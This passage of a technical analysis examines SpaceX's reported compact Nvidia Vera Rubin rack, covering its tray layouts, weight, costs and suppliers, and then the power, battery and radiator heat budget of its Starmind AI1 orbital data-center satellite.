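The compute trays offer some room for that in their front half, where the network cards are. Nvidia's product page lists ConnectX-9 network cards and BlueField-4 processors, which handle data traffic and security. Together, the ConnectX-9 cards give the 72 GPUs about 115 terabits per second in each direction for traffic to other racks. A satellite with one rack has no other rack to connect to, and its laser and radio links would carry a small fraction of that traffic, so most of the cards could be removed. The space Nvidia once set aside for the CPX processor may also be free.

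On the ground, however, SpaceX needs fast networking to join thousands of racks into one cluster. Musk said in August that the company would use the same form factor there, according to New Project Media's *Musk says SpaceX targeting 20 GW of AI power and cooling infrastructure*. SpaceX could put the network cards in a separate module and leave it off the satellites, or keep them in the trays and accept a larger machine in orbit.

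### How 27 trays could fit

Neither SpaceX nor SemiAnalysis has published a layout, so the arrangements below are inferences from the number of trays and the back-to-back design.

The simplest layout has 18 compute trays stacked on one side of the midplane and the nine switch trays on the other. It is 18 rack units (0.80 meters) high, twice the rumored height.

To reach nine units, SpaceX could put the compute trays in two columns. Each of the nine rows would then have two compute trays side by side at the front and one switch tray behind them, leaving half the space at the back for coolant pipes and power converters. The machine would be twice as wide as the standard rack, at least where the trays are.

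Another possibility is to lay the 18-unit stack on its side, so that the trays stand upright in a row 0.80 meters long. The machine's height would then depend on the width of its trays. Ordinary 19-inch server equipment fits an opening about 450 millimeters wide, or slightly more than ten rack units, so slightly narrower trays would give a 9U machine. Kyber already uses upright blades. Nvidia describes its compute blades as standing "like books on a shelf", up to 18 in a chassis, with the switch blades behind a midplane. Kessel also has 18 compute trays. This is the more natural reading of "horizontal", and it fits SemiAnalysis's nickname of "mini Kyber", although the nickname is weak evidence for the layout.

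Both nine-unit layouts need about the same volume. The table gives this volume in tray spaces, each one rack unit high and as wide and deep as the standard rack. The figures exclude the thickness of the midplane and any extra room for pipes.

| Arrangement | Tray spaces | Share of the standard rack |
|---|---|---|
| Standard rack | 48 | 100% |
| Nine rows, double width, today's trays on both sides of the midplane | 36 | 75% |
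| The 27 trays with nothing around them | 27 | 56% |
| Nine rows, double width, trays half as deep | 18 | 38% |
| Nine units at the standard width and depth | 9 | 19% |

Putting today's trays back to back doubles the depth, which uses up most of the space saved in height. The design saves a lot of volume only if the trays also become shallower. For compute trays, that would mean moving or dropping most of what is in the front half. Switch trays would need a similar cut, and it is unclear whether four switch chips with their cooling and power conversion would fit in half the depth.

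The smallest version in the table looks unlikely. It would have eight GPUs per rack unit, compared with four in a compute tray today and an average of 1.5 across the standard rack. Dell's densest Rubin system holds up to 144 GPUs in a rack, only twice as many as the standard rack, according to Converge Digest's *Dell Unveils Vera Rubin Rack Supporting 144 GPUs*. Dell also links its GPUs in groups of four, so its rack doesn't need the standard rack's nine switch trays.

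SpaceX stacks its Starlink communications satellites flat on top of each other, so the thickness of each satellite limits how many fit in the rocket. If Starmind satellites travel the same way, a machine only 0.40 meters thick would help fit more of them. But comparing that thickness with the 2.13-meter height of a standard rack exaggerates the benefit, because SpaceX could also lay a standard rack on its side. Data center racks are commonly about 0.6 meters wide, so a rack on its side would be only about 50% thicker than a 9U machine.

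### Nvidia's figure of one-third

According to TechSpot, Nvidia says that the cable-free design of Kyber Galaxy, the space version it announced in December, fits the hardware into about a third of the space, and Ian Buck told reporters that it was about three times smaller and lighter than the racks on Earth. The Taiwanese newspaper Liberty Times (自由時報) gives the same one-third figure and a weight of about 500 kilograms in *輝達攜手SpaceX打造太空超級電腦！500公斤搭載72顆Rubin GPU、2027年升空* (2026). Both articles cover the same announcement, so their agreement doesn't independently confirm the figures.

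At first sight, a third of the size and 9U contradict each other, since a third of 48 units is 16. They are compatible if Nvidia means volume and the machine is wider or deeper than the standard rack:

(1 ÷ 3) ÷ (9 ÷ 48) ≈ 1.8

A 9U machine with a third of the volume would therefore cover 1.8 times the floor area. At the same depth, its width would increase from 0.6 meters to about 1.07 meters. Eighteen upright trays take up 0.80 meters of that width, leaving 0.27 meters for manifolds, wiring and the outer structure.

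So the figures could all describe one fairly plausible machine. But they would fit just as well if Kyber Galaxy were a 16-unit stack of standard width and depth, and Kessel were something else. Nvidia's "about a third" could also include the 38 percent in the table.

### The weight and what it saves at launch

Buck's comparison implies that the standard rack weighs about 1,500 kilograms:

500 kg × 3 = 1,500 kg

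1,500 kg − 500 kg = 1,000 kg saved per rack

"About three times" is a rounded figure. If the true ratio is between 2.5 and 3.5, the standard rack weighs 1,250 to 1,750 kilograms, and the weight saving is 750 to 1,250 kilograms.

TechSpot notes that it is unclear whether the 500 kilograms include the radiators, solar arrays and other satellite hardware. They probably don't, because Buck was comparing the machine with ground racks, which have none of these, and likened its weight to a typical satellite payload, the equipment a satellite carries to do its job. If Nvidia reached 500 kilograms partly by moving equipment from the rack to the rest of the satellite, the overall saving is smaller. For example, if 200 kilograms of power converters and energy storage move to the body of the satellite, the saving falls from 1,000 kilograms to 800.

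The target is still demanding. Even if the midplane, busbar, manifolds, coolant and frame weighed nothing, 500 kilograms divided among 27 trays would allow only 18.5 kilograms each. Each compute tray has to fit four GPUs, two CPUs, their circuit boards and metal cold plates within that weight. This is another reason to think the trays differ from Nvidia's standard ones.

The weight doesn't rule out a smaller machine. At 500 kilograms, a 9U unit with the standard width and depth would be about 1.8 times as dense as the standard rack. Packed electronics and metal can reach that density, but they would leave little room for pipes and connectors.

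FUNDA's unverified order is for 6,000 racks. Saving 1,000 kilograms on each would cut the constellation's total launch mass by 6,000 tonnes, equal to 60 flights of a rocket that carries 100 tonnes.

### What the density costs

A smaller machine gives off as much heat as a larger one with the same chips. The standard rack's highest rating is 220 kilowatts, which averages 4.6 kilowatts per rack unit. The same power in nine units would average 24 kilowatts per unit. SpaceX's AI1 satellite can supply a peak of 150 kilowatts for computing, according to Notebookcheck, which would still average almost 17 kilowatts per unit.

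The coolant has to carry all of this heat away through less space. Water that warms by 10°C on its way through the machine has to flow at about 5.3 liters per second to remove 220 kilowatts. Pushing the same flow through a pipe of half the diameter takes roughly 30 times the pressure. That requires stronger pumps, which use more power and are another part that can wear out.

If two trays are side by side, designers might save pipes by sending the coolant through one and then the other, but the second tray would receive coolant that the first has already heated. Nvidia designed the standard rack for coolant at 45°C. If each tray warms it by 10°C, the second one gets it at 55°C and returns it at 65°C. Hotter coolant helps in space because a hot radiator gives off more heat than a cool one of the same size. But chips, their packaging, circuit boards and power modules must all stay within certain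 temperature ranges, as FundaAI, the name under which FUNDA publishes, pointed out in an article from before the Kessel reports. The GPUs in the second tray would reach their limit first and might have to run more slowly than the rest.

Power delivery wastes less energy as heat because a busbar 0.4 meters long has about a fifth of the resistance of one that runs the full height of a standard rack. But the current is still 4,400 amperes at 220 kilowatts, which would be about 490 amperes per row in a nine-row machine. The connectors and copper for that current are harder to fit because they have to share the back of the machine with the switch trays and the coolant.

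Raising the voltage to 800 volts, which Nvidia plans to use for Kyber, would cut the current needed for the same 220 kilowatts to 275 amperes. Nvidia says the change removes the need for 200-kilogram copper busbars to feed a single rack. That figure presumably applies to much more powerful racks than this one, but saving copper still matters in a machine that is supposed to weigh 500 kilograms in total. However, the trays would then need space for converters that bring 800 volts down to the roughly one volt the chips use.

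Dense packing also makes repairs harder, which matters more on the ground than in orbit, where there are no technicians. Technicians would need access to both sides of a back-to-back machine, so SpaceX couldn't place it against a wall or another row of racks. If pipes and power connections fill the remaining gaps, technicians may have to disconnect working parts to reach a broken one.

Compactness is also less useful on the ground. Five 9U machines would fit in the height of one 48-unit rack, giving it 360 GPUs, but they would draw up to 1,100 kilowatts. Dell's 144-GPU rack supports a little over 300 kilowatts. Few data centers could power and cool a 360-GPU rack, so most of the space saved would stay empty. According to New Project Media, Musk argues that using the same design on the ground will be simpler, cheaper and more effective than using conventional racks. Simplicity and cost would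 have to justify it there, because floor space is a small part of what an AI data center costs.

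## Buying Nvidia's chips without Nvidia's boards

Most customers receive Nvidia's processors on circuit boards that Nvidia designed. SpaceX reportedly plans to buy the processors alone and have other companies make the boards. This would give the company more choice of suppliers, but the direct savings look small compared with the price of the processors.

### The stages at which AI hardware is sold

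Server manufacturers number the stages of assembly as levels, abbreviated "L". Chu and colleagues describe who does each stage for the standard rack.

| Stage | What the buyer receives | Who assembles it |
|---|---|---|
| Chip package | A processor in its housing; a GPU package includes its fast memory | Nvidia's chip suppliers |
| Board (L6) | A circuit board with two GPUs and one CPU | Mainly Wistron and Foxconn |
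| Compute tray (L10) | Two such boards with network cards, power conversion and cooling | Foxconn, Quanta and Wistron on automated lines; smaller firms by hand |
| Rack (L11) | All the trays in a frame, with power and coolant connections | Various server manufacturers |

In the Blackwell generation, Nvidia sold the board, and many manufacturers built their own trays around it. ServerNews writes that with Vera Rubin, Nvidia now offers finished trays and racks. Tom's Hardware's *JP Morgan says Nvidia is gearing up to sell entire AI servers* reported that the bank expected Nvidia to supply complete L10 trays, with the processors, memory, network cards and cooling already installed. According to TrendForce (2025), that would leave manufacturers little design work, although Wistron said it was still doing the work.

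Chu and colleagues describe a slightly looser arrangement, in which large customers can still replace a few modules at the front of the tray. The accounts differ on who sells the tray, but in all of them a standard rack comes with Nvidia's processor boards.

### What SpaceX would buy

According to IT之家, SpaceX would buy chip packages instead of Nvidia's L6 boards. 财联社 and ServerNews add that Nvidia would supply the GPUs, CPUs, switches and networking parts, and other companies would supply everything else. "Switches" could mean either switch chips or finished switch trays. SpaceX would have to design only the compute side and the midplane if Nvidia supplies finished trays, but would also need a 32-layer board for each of the nine switch trays if Nvidia supplies only the chips.

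The compute side alone is a large job. Each rack needs 36 boards that can deliver up to 2,300 watts to each GPU and carry its NVLink signals to the edge of the tray with very little loss. Cooling is also delicate, because the liquid metal that carries heat from the GPU's lid to the cold plate would corrode the lid without a layer of gold (Chu et al.). Nvidia has solved these problems for its own board. SpaceX would have to license Nvidia's solutions, copy them or develop its own, and then test the result.

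SpaceX could start from Nvidia's rack architecture, which SiliconANGLE (2025) reported Nvidia was donating to the Open Compute Project, an industry group that shares data center designs. But that architecture doesn't help with Kessel's main midplane.

### How much it could save

stock-llm-wiki's *VR200 BOM拆解與ODM格局* (2026), a machine-written summary of analyst research, gives Morgan Stanley's May 2026 estimate of what goes into a standard rack priced at $7.8 million. The figures are secondhand and good only for rough comparisons.

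| Part of the rack | Estimated cost | Share of price |
|---|---|---|
| GPUs | $3,960,000 | 51% |
| Memory for the CPUs | $2,002,000 | 26% |
| Assembly | $150,000 | 1.9% |
| Circuit boards | $117,000 | 1.5% |
| Power supplies | $76,000 | 1.0% |
| Liquid cooling | $72,000 | 0.9% |
| Everything else | $1,427,000 | 18% |

"Everything else" presumably includes the CPUs, switch chips and network cards, which SpaceX would still buy from Nvidia. SpaceX could bargain most easily over assembly, boards, power supplies and cooling, which come to about $415,000. A 20 percent discount on those would save $83,000 per rack, or about 1 percent of the price. With 43 percent of midplanes usable, that saving would pay for the midplane only if each one made, including the unusable ones, cost less than about $36,000. This doesn't count what SpaceX saves on cable cartridges.

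Memory could matter much more. The CPUs' memory comes in separate plug-in modules, which Nvidia buys in bulk for all its customers. In February, Chu and colleagues estimated that Nvidia paid $6.77 per gigabyte, compared with a market contract price of $10.63. A fully equipped rack has about 55,300 gigabytes:

55,300 GB × ($10.63 − $6.77) ≈ $213,000

If SpaceX had to pay the market price, this loss would be more than twice the $83,000 saving. However, Morgan Stanley's later figure works out to $36 per gigabyte. Rising memory prices may explain the whole difference, but if some of it is Nvidia's markup, SpaceX could save more on memory than on all the boards. The reports on Kessel don't say who would supply these modules.

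SpaceX could also save money by leaving out components. Patel, Chu and Tseng (2024) argued in *GB200 Hardware Architecture* that Nvidia equips its standard designs for the worst case to sell more hardware. They expected most Blackwell customers to reject the two BlueField cards that Nvidia recommended for each tray. But customers could omit the cards without designing their own boards.

### What happened when Amazon and Meta customized

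Amazon wanted to keep its own network cards in its Blackwell racks. According to Patel and colleagues, Nvidia's cards sat on top of the processor board and shared its cold plate, so Amazon needed an adapter board, extra switch chips to connect its cards to the processors, and new cooling calculations. Amazon's cards also needed more air than a tray one rack unit high could provide, so it had to use trays twice as high. Patel and colleagues expected these changes to delay Amazon's racks, and wrote that Google had chosen Nvidia's cards to avoid the same trouble. By February 2026, according to Chu and colleagues, Amazon was using Nvidia's cards in many of its later Blackwell racks.

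Meta's version used a different processor board, called Ariel, which paired each GPU with its own CPU instead of sharing one CPU between two GPUs. Meta did this because its recommendation systems, which choose what users see, need a lot of CPU power and memory. The change made the rack more expensive, and Patel and colleagues expected Meta to use Ariel only for its largest recommendation systems and to buy mostly ordinary racks.

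Amazon and Meta each had a specific technical need, and both left Nvidia's NVLink cabling in place. Kessel would change the processor boards and the NVLink connections at once. This is riskier because a poor NVLink path could prevent the 72 GPUs from working as one machine, whereas a poor network card only slows traffic between racks. SpaceX also has a stronger reason to take the risk, because it needs a rack that can operate in orbit and the other two companies did not.

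Vera Rubin leaves less room for such changes. Chu and colleagues write that a customer's own modules must now match the shape and size of Nvidia's, and that cloud companies were redesigning their network cards to fit. Amazon still has a version with its own cards. SpaceX would avoid these limits by designing the whole tray, but it would have no working Nvidia tray to fall back on if its design failed tests. 财联社 says SpaceX would take over the integration risk that Nvidia now bears. For example, if a rack lost data between two GPUs, SpaceX's engineers would have to work out whether the fault was in Nvidia's chip, another company's board or their own design.

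### What Nvidia gains and loses

Nvidia would sell as many processors per rack as before. If SpaceX used Kessel for a tenth of its 13-gigawatt ground target, or about 5,900 racks, the GPUs would be worth $23.4 billion and all the circuit boards $0.7 billion at Morgan Stanley's prices. Nvidia would lose only part of that $0.7 billion, plus any profit it makes on memory and other parts.

财联社 also expects Nvidia to lose some of its influence over suppliers. Nvidia gets good prices partly because it orders for nearly all its customers, and a customer that buys its own boards and memory makes those orders smaller. One customer would have a modest effect unless others followed.

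ServerNews thinks other large customers might follow SpaceX's example if Kessel works. It thinks this could also help Nvidia, because the big cloud companies are developing their own AI chips, and more freedom to design the rest of the machine might persuade them to keep buying Nvidia's. SpaceX fits this argument, since Musk has promised to use only Nvidia's GPUs.

Few other companies are likely to follow, though. 龙 reported that Nvidia's own back-to-back design, the NVL72x2, had already failed to win over cloud companies. Google's decision on network cards suggests that even companies with strong hardware teams will give up a custom part to get machines sooner. Nvidia can also refuse to sell bare packages. Tom's Hardware's *Examining Nvidia's 60 exaflop Vera Rubin POD* describes how Nvidia's basic product has grown from the GPU to the rack and, increasingly, to groups of 40 racks. An exception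 for a customer that needs satellite hardware and co-designs it with Nvidia would be easier to contain than a general change of policy.

### Possible suppliers

IT之家, 财联社 and ServerNews name no suppliers for Kessel. The most specific claim comes from a stock tip in the Taiwanese outlet Newtalk, *輝達攜手SpaceX布局太空AI！分析師點名台股「這三檔」受惠* (2026). An analyst says three companies could benefit from a space computer with an 84-layer midplane: Elite Material, which makes laminates; Lotes, which makes connectors; and Foxconn. The article mentions no orders and recommends buying the shares, so this is rumor. It also attributes the 84-layer board to the system that Nvidia and SpaceX announced together, which may be a mix-up with the reports on Kessel. The analyst expects "related products" to sell for more than $5,000, but doesn't make clear whether that is the price of a finished midplane or of its laminate.

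Victory Giant (胜宏科技), a Chinese manufacturer, would be the obvious supplier of circuit boards. 虎嗅网's *英伟达的芯片很牛逼，但它能离开国产的PCB吗？* (2026), a reposted commentary, estimates that the company makes 50 to 55 percent of the boards in Rubin systems. But SpaceX may prefer another supplier, since it buys boards for its existing satellites mainly from Taiwanese and Japanese companies with factories outside China, in countries such as Thailand and Vietnam, according to industry sources cited in DIGITIMES's *SpaceX自建產線動向受矚 台廠衛星PCB大單仍穩如泰山* (2026). The same policy for Kessel would rule out boards made in China.

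SpaceX also wants to make its own circuit boards. Wang (2026) reported in *SpaceX's in-house PCB ambitions unlikely to dent Taiwan suppliers, industry says* that the industry expected little effect on Taiwanese suppliers. The report does not discuss Kessel, and an 84-layer midplane would be an extremely hard first product for a new factory.

Customers also take 12 to 24 months to approve a new supplier of such boards, according to 虎嗅网. If SpaceX had begun only when the news broke in November 2026, approval would come between late 2027 and late 2028, too late for most of its 2027 construction. To have racks ready in 2027, SpaceX must have started earlier or be using suppliers already qualified for similar work.

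Assembly would probably stay with the companies that build Nvidia's trays. In June, before the reports on Kessel, *SpaceX明年要部署1GW太空算力，服务器机柜和光通信产业链“闻风而动* (叶) relayed an industry expectation that Foxconn, Quanta and Wistron would assemble the racks for orbit, and that SpaceX would adapt them for space and build them into satellites. *SpaceX's AI spending surge opens doors to direct orders for Taiwan ODMs* (Tu, 2026) names the same three companies as candidates for direct orders, after SpaceX secured $40 billion in financing commitments for GPUs and equipment. That sum would buy about 5,100 standard racks at $7.8 million each. Neither article reports a contract for Kessel.

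### The data centers on the ground

In early November 2026, Knuhtsen and colleagues wrote that SpaceX had raised its 2027 target for data centers on the ground from 10 gigawatts to about 13 in two months. They compare this with all the data center capacity Google has built since 1999. They had identified locations for more than 9 gigawatts, including the 3.6 under construction, but not for the remaining nearly 4 gigawatts of the target.

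Much of the work is at Colossus 2, on the border of Tennessee and Mississippi, which Knuhtsen and colleagues expect to add 2 gigawatts in just under a year. One building there took about five months, and they expect the next to take four. SpaceX is also building at Starbase, its rocket campus in Texas. They think it is likely to build another data center at TeraFab, Musk's planned chip factory in Texas, which it would rent out. Their estimates are based partly on overhead images and local filings, so other people can check the construction much more easily than Kessel's design.

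Electricity may limit the program first. According to the same analysis, Musk controls just over 8 gigawatts of power supply, less than the capacity due to come online. DIGITIMES's *SpaceX推進太空資料中心 Starbase擬建4.3 GW燃料電池電廠* (2026) reports plans for a 4.3-gigawatt fuel-cell plant at Starbase, and lists the number of chips needed and environmental rules as further problems.

### Whether ground racks could pay for the design

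Designing and testing a rack costs about the same whether SpaceX builds a hundred or ten thousand. The number it needs to break even is:

racks needed = one-time cost ÷ net saving per rack

Suppose development costs $500 million, a figure invented for illustration. At a net saving of $83,000 per rack, SpaceX would need about 6,000 racks to recover that cost, as many as in FUNDA's unverified order for orbit. On the ground, those racks would use about a tenth of the 2027 target, or a little over a third of what is already under construction. SpaceX could fall far short of that target and still build enough racks to break even. If only 100 racks flew and none stayed on the ground, each would carry $5 million of the development cost, well over half the price of a standard rack.

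The saving per rack is the weak point in this estimate. If an expensive midplane reduced it to $20,000, SpaceX would need 25,000 racks, or 5.5 gigawatts, to break even. If Kessel cost more than the standard rack, each one used on the ground would add to the loss.

Delay could cost more than any of this. 叶 reports that Anthropic pays SpaceX $1.25 billion a month for access to 220,000 older Nvidia GPUs, which is about $5,700 per GPU, or $409,000 for 72. At that rate, a rack that starts work a month late would lose about as much revenue as its assembly, boards, power supplies and cooling cost together, and six days of delay would cancel an $83,000 saving. SpaceX can limit this risk by installing standard racks until Kessel is ready, but that leaves fewer places for Kessel.

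These sums leave out what SpaceX could learn from ground racks to improve the satellites. With thousands of midplanes in ordinary data centers, it could see which contacts and plated holes fail, and technicians could take the failed boards apart. SpaceX might accept a small loss on each ground rack for that information if it really intends to launch thousands of racks into orbit.

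## Power and heat on the Starmind satellite

A rack in orbit has no electricity grid and no air or water to cool it, so the satellite has to supply the power and get rid of the heat. GeekRadar's *NVIDIA’s Kyber Galaxy fits 72 GPUs into a smaller box* (2026) points out that even if Nvidia gets the computer down to 500 kilograms, radiators, solar power and data links will determine what it can do in orbit.

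### The June design and its revision

SpaceX presented AI1 in a video on June 8, 2026, three days before it was due to price its IPO. According to Tom's Hardware's *Elon Musk's first-gen orbital data center craft*, the computing hardware would draw 120 kilowatts on average and 150 at peak. Once unfolded, the satellite would be 70 meters across and 20 meters tall, with up to 110 square meters of liquid-filled radiators. It would orbit at about 600 kilometers, which Notebookcheck says keeps it clear of SpaceX's planned Starlink satellites. SpaceX also gave the satellite's power as 70 kilowatts per ton. If that refers to peak power, the whole satellite would weigh about 2.1 tons.

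Musk compared this power with that of one GB300 rack, from Nvidia's Blackwell generation, which draws about 140 kilowatts. The satellite's power was too low for a standard Rubin rack, which is rated at 180 to 220 kilowatts. On July 16, Musk raised the peak to about 250 kilowatts, with help from batteries, and the average to about 160. According to Basenor's *SpaceX Starmind AI Satellite* (2026), a retailer's blog post that relays his announcement, Musk said the average is lower because GPUs that answer questions around the clock average about two-thirds of their peak power. *SpaceX unveils $100B Louisiana spaceport, targets 175 kW NVIDIA AI system* (Buntz, 2026) reports that the average rose again in August, to 175 kilowatts. Even the 250-kilowatt peak is only half the 500 kilowatts per rack implied by Jeff Pu's forecast of 10,000 racks and 5 gigawatts.

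The solar array and the radiators reportedly grew too. Hively gives 210 kilowatts for the array and 1,700 square feet (158 square meters) for the radiators, while Buntz mentions solar wings of about 75 meters and radiator panels of 30 meters. In October, Musk said each satellite would have more than 250 kilowatts of solar panels, according to *Каждый спутник Star Mind от Маска получит панели мощностью свыше 250 кВт* (Jin, 2026).

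| | June 2026 | Later figures |
|---|---|---|
| Average power for computing | 120 kW | 160 kW (July), 175 kW (August) |
| Peak power for computing | 150 kW | 250 kW, with batteries |
| Solar array | 150 kW | 210 kW (August), over 250 kW (October) |
| Span | 70 m | About 75 m |
| Radiators | Up to 110 m² | About 158 m² |

The new sizes are less certain than the new power figures. In mid-August, SpaceX's *STARMIND* web page still listed the June power and dimensions. But the two reports on the radiators are consistent with each other. If the original 110 square meters of radiators ran the satellite's full height of 20 meters, they would be 5.5 meters wide in total. Extending them to 30 meters at the same width would give 165 square meters, close to Hively's figure.

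### From sunlight to the chips

Above the atmosphere, sunlight delivers about 1,361 watts per square meter. Quartz reports that AI1's panels turn 250 of those watts into electricity, or 18 percent. The area of the June array follows from that:

150,000 W ÷ 250 W/m² = 600 m²

At the same output per square meter, an array would need 840 square meters to produce 210 kilowatts and 1,000 to produce 250. The span has grown by only about 7 percent, so either the wings would have to be wider, going from an average of 8.6 meters to 13.3 for the 1,000-square-meter array, or the cells would have to produce more power per square meter. SpaceX hasn't said which it plans.

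An array of this size is a fairly modest step for the company. Jin puts the spans of successive Starlink satellites at about 11, 30 and 60 meters. However, gabzotronic explains in *Orbital Data Centres* that larger panels need more folds to fit into a rocket and that they make a satellite harder to turn.

Most of the sunlight that hits the panels becomes heat. If a panel absorbs 90 percent of the light and converts 250 watts per square meter to electricity, about 975 watts per square meter remain as heat. The panel radiates this heat from its front and back and settles at around 40°C, with no pumps or coolant. The June array would shed about 585 kilowatts this way, several times what the chips produce. It can do this because the heat is already spread over 600 square meters. The chips produce their heat in a machine the size of a large cabinet, so a liquid has to carry it to a surface big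 enough to radiate it.

The voltage converters between the panels and the chips lose a few percent of the power as heat. Almost all the electricity that reaches the chips also turns into heat, because computing stores no energy and the laser links carry very little away. The radiators therefore have to shed all the power the computing hardware draws, plus the losses in the converters and pumps.

A 210-kilowatt array powering 175 kilowatts of computing has 35 kilowatts left for those losses, the satellite's other systems and battery charging. The 210- and 250-kilowatt figures may describe the same array, since panels that produce 250 kilowatts when new would deliver 210 after losing 16 percent to aging and conversion. Or SpaceX may have enlarged the array between August and October.

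### Time in shadow

A satellite at 600 kilometers circles the Earth every 97 minutes and, in an unfavorable orbit, would spend up to 35 of those minutes in the Earth's shadow. AI1 will use a sun-synchronous orbit, whose plane turns about one degree a day and so keeps nearly the same angle to the Sun all year. The best sun-synchronous orbit for solar power is the dawn-dusk orbit, which follows the line between day and night. SpaceX promises continuous sunlight on its page, which implies that AI1 will use a dawn-dusk orbit.

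Even in this orbit, sunlight isn't quite continuous. Because the Earth's axis is tilted, the satellite passes through the Earth's shadow on every orbit for about three months around one solstice. At 600 kilometers, the longest passes last about 21 minutes. The geometry puts the satellite in sunlight for about 96 percent of the year, slightly less than the 98 percent that Hively reports. A higher orbit would reach 98 percent.

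The yearly average says little about the batteries, which have to cover the longest pass:

175 kW × (21 ÷ 60) h ≈ 61 kWh

That is about the capacity of an electric car's battery. The satellite would need more capacity in practice, because fully draining a battery wears it out, and this one would go through nearly 1,400 cycles each shadow season.

Recharging is harder because, in the worst weeks, the array is in sunlight for only 76 of every 97 minutes. A 210-kilowatt array then averages 165 kilowatts, which even before losses is less than the 175 kilowatts the computing hardware uses on average. SpaceX would have to slow the chips during those weeks. A 250-kilowatt array would average 196 kilowatts, which may be one reason for the higher October figure. Slowing the chips only while the satellite is in shadow would also work, and would allow smaller batteries.

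Batteries also cover peaks in demand. When the chips draw 250 kilowatts and the array produces 210, the batteries must supply at least 40 kilowatts. Ten minutes of this would use 6.7 kilowatt-hours, a small part of what the longest shadow requires. A battery big enough for the shadow season can therefore handle ordinary peaks.

### Why only radiation works

On the ground, hot coolant passes its heat to outside air or water. Both of the usual ways to move heat, conduction and convection, need matter to carry it, and a vacuum has practically none. The satellite can lose heat only by thermal radiation, the infrared light that every warm surface gives off:

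power = emissivity × 5.67×10⁻⁸ × area × temperature⁴

Power is in watts, area in square meters and temperature in kelvins, which are degrees Celsius plus 273. Emissivity runs from 0 to 1 and compares the surface with a perfect radiator. A good white coating reaches about 0.9. A flat panel radiates from both faces, so each square meter of panel has two square meters of surface. If we ignore any heat the panel absorbs, one square meter at 45°C (318 kelvins) sheds:

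0.9 × 5.67×10⁻⁸ × 2 × 318⁴ ≈ 1,040 W

At this temperature, AI1 would need about 168 square meters of panel for 175 kilowatts and about 240 square meters for 250 kilowatts. The next table also shows how hot radiators of the two reported sizes would have to be.

| Heat to shed | Panel area needed at 45°C | Temperature with 110 m² | Temperature with 158 m² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 120 kW (June average) | 115 m² | 48°C | 21°C |
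| 150 kW (June peak) | 144 m² | 67°C | 37°C |
| 175 kW (August average) | 168 m² | 80°C | 50°C |
| 250 kW (August peak) | 240 m² | 113°C | 80°C |

The June design had to shed an average of 1.09 kilowatts per square meter of radiator, and the revised design 1.11. SpaceX therefore seems to have enlarged the radiators almost exactly in proportion to average power, which makes Hively's figure more believable. It also means that either the radiators run much hotter at peak power or the peaks have to be short.

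These temperatures assume that SpaceX's figure is the area of one face of the panels. If it included both faces, the panels would be half as large and would have to run at 109°C to radiate even the June average of 120 kilowatts. That is too hot for cooling chips, so the figure is more likely the area of one face.

How long a peak can last depends on how much heat the satellite can absorb. At peak, the chips produce 75 kilowatts more than average. If the rack weighs 500 kilograms and each kilogram takes about 0.5 kilojoules to warm by one degree, the extra heat warms it by 0.3°C per second, or 18°C in a minute. The coolant and radiators would slow this warming. AI1 could therefore absorb bursts of seconds, or perhaps a minute or two, before its radiators had to run hotter. Musk's remark that GPUs average two-thirds of peak power doesn't show whether the peaks last seconds or hours.

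Radiated heat rises with the fourth power of temperature, so a hotter radiator can be much smaller. According to Buntz, Musk told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in February that running 20 percent hotter, in kelvins, would halve the radiator's mass. The arithmetic is right, since 1.2⁴ is 2.07, but a 20 percent increase would raise the temperature from 318 to 382 kelvins, or from 45°C to 109°C. Musk was describing how to design chips for space, and Nvidia did not design Rubin that way.

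### Heat from the Sun and the Earth

Real radiators also absorb heat, which reduces how much they can shed. A panel with a fresh white coating might absorb 20 percent of the sunlight that hits it. If it faced the Sun directly, it would absorb about 270 watts per square meter, a quarter of what it gives off at 45°C. Ultraviolet light darkens such coatings, so the panel would absorb more sunlight as it aged.

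Designers avoid most of this by turning the radiators edge-on to the Sun. A photograph published by the World Economic Forum (2026) shows that the International Space Station's radiators are separate from its solar panels and at right angles to them. The same arrangement would suit AI1, because the Sun stays in nearly the same direction in a dawn-dusk orbit.

The Earth's heat is harder to avoid because, from 600 kilometers, the Earth fills about 30 percent of the sky and emits an average of around 240 watts of infrared per square meter. A surface that emits infrared well also absorbs it well. A radiator with its edge toward the Earth absorbs about 110 watts per square meter of panel, and one parallel to the ground absorbs about 180. This absorbed heat raises the area needed to radiate 175 kilowatts at 45°C from 168 square meters to between 187 and 203. Alternatively, 158 square meters of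 radiator would have to run at 57 to 62°C instead of 50.

Sunlight reflected from the Earth adds little heat along the line between day and night. The radiators may also face the satellite's warm solar wings. How much heat they absorb from the wings depends on the satellite's layout, which SpaceX hasn't published in detail.

### How hot the coolant can be

Nvidia's 45°C figure for the standard rack is the temperature of the coolant entering it. If the coolant warms by 10°C in the rack, it reaches the radiators at 55°C and must leave them at 45°C, for an average of 50°C. At that average, 158 square meters of radiator shed 175 kilowatts in ideal conditions, so the revised radiators match Nvidia's requirement almost exactly, with no margin. With heat from the Earth included, the coolant would return to the chips at 52 to 57°C.

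The chips may tolerate warmer coolant, because 45°C isn't necessarily the limit. Warming the coolant warms the chips by the same amount. Suppose, for illustration, that a GPU drawing 2,300 watts runs 40°C hotter than its coolant. With coolant at 45°C it would be at 85°C, and with coolant at 57°C it would be at 97°C, which is undesirably hot for the chip and the memory beside it. At Nvidia's more efficient setting of 1,800 watts, the difference shrinks to about 31°C, so with 57°C coolant the GPU would be at about 88°C.

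SpaceX would probably choose the lower power setting, which rates the rack at 180 kilowatts. That is close to AI1's average, so the satellite could run the rack close to that rating for long periods. At the higher setting, rated at 220 kilowatts, the rack would need 198 square meters of ideal radiator at 50°C, and the satellite has 158.

A heat pump, the device inside a refrigerator, could make the radiators hotter than the coolant. But moving heat from 45°C to 113°C takes at least 21 kilowatts of electricity for every 100 kilowatts of heat, and real heat pumps need considerably more. The satellite would have to generate that electricity and then shed it as heat too. SpaceX presents the absence of chillers as an advantage of AI1 on its page, so the company doesn't seem to plan to use a heat pump.

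SpaceX hasn't named the coolant. According to TechSpot (2026), ammonia is more plausible than water. Ammonia freezes at −78°C, so it stays liquid if the chips stop and the radiators cool down, while plain water could freeze and burst the pipes. However, ammonia needs about 18 atmospheres of pressure to stay liquid at 45°C and about 41 at 80°C, so hotter radiators need stronger, heavier pipes. Damp ammonia also corrodes copper, the usual material for the cold plates on the chips. The space station avoids a similar conflict between fluids by using water indoors and ammonia outside, with heat exchangers between the loops. On AI1, such an exchanger would make the radiators run a few degrees cooler, so they would have to be larger. The design includes redundant pumping loops and shielding so that one meteoroid strike doesn't stop the cooling.

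### The space station's radiators

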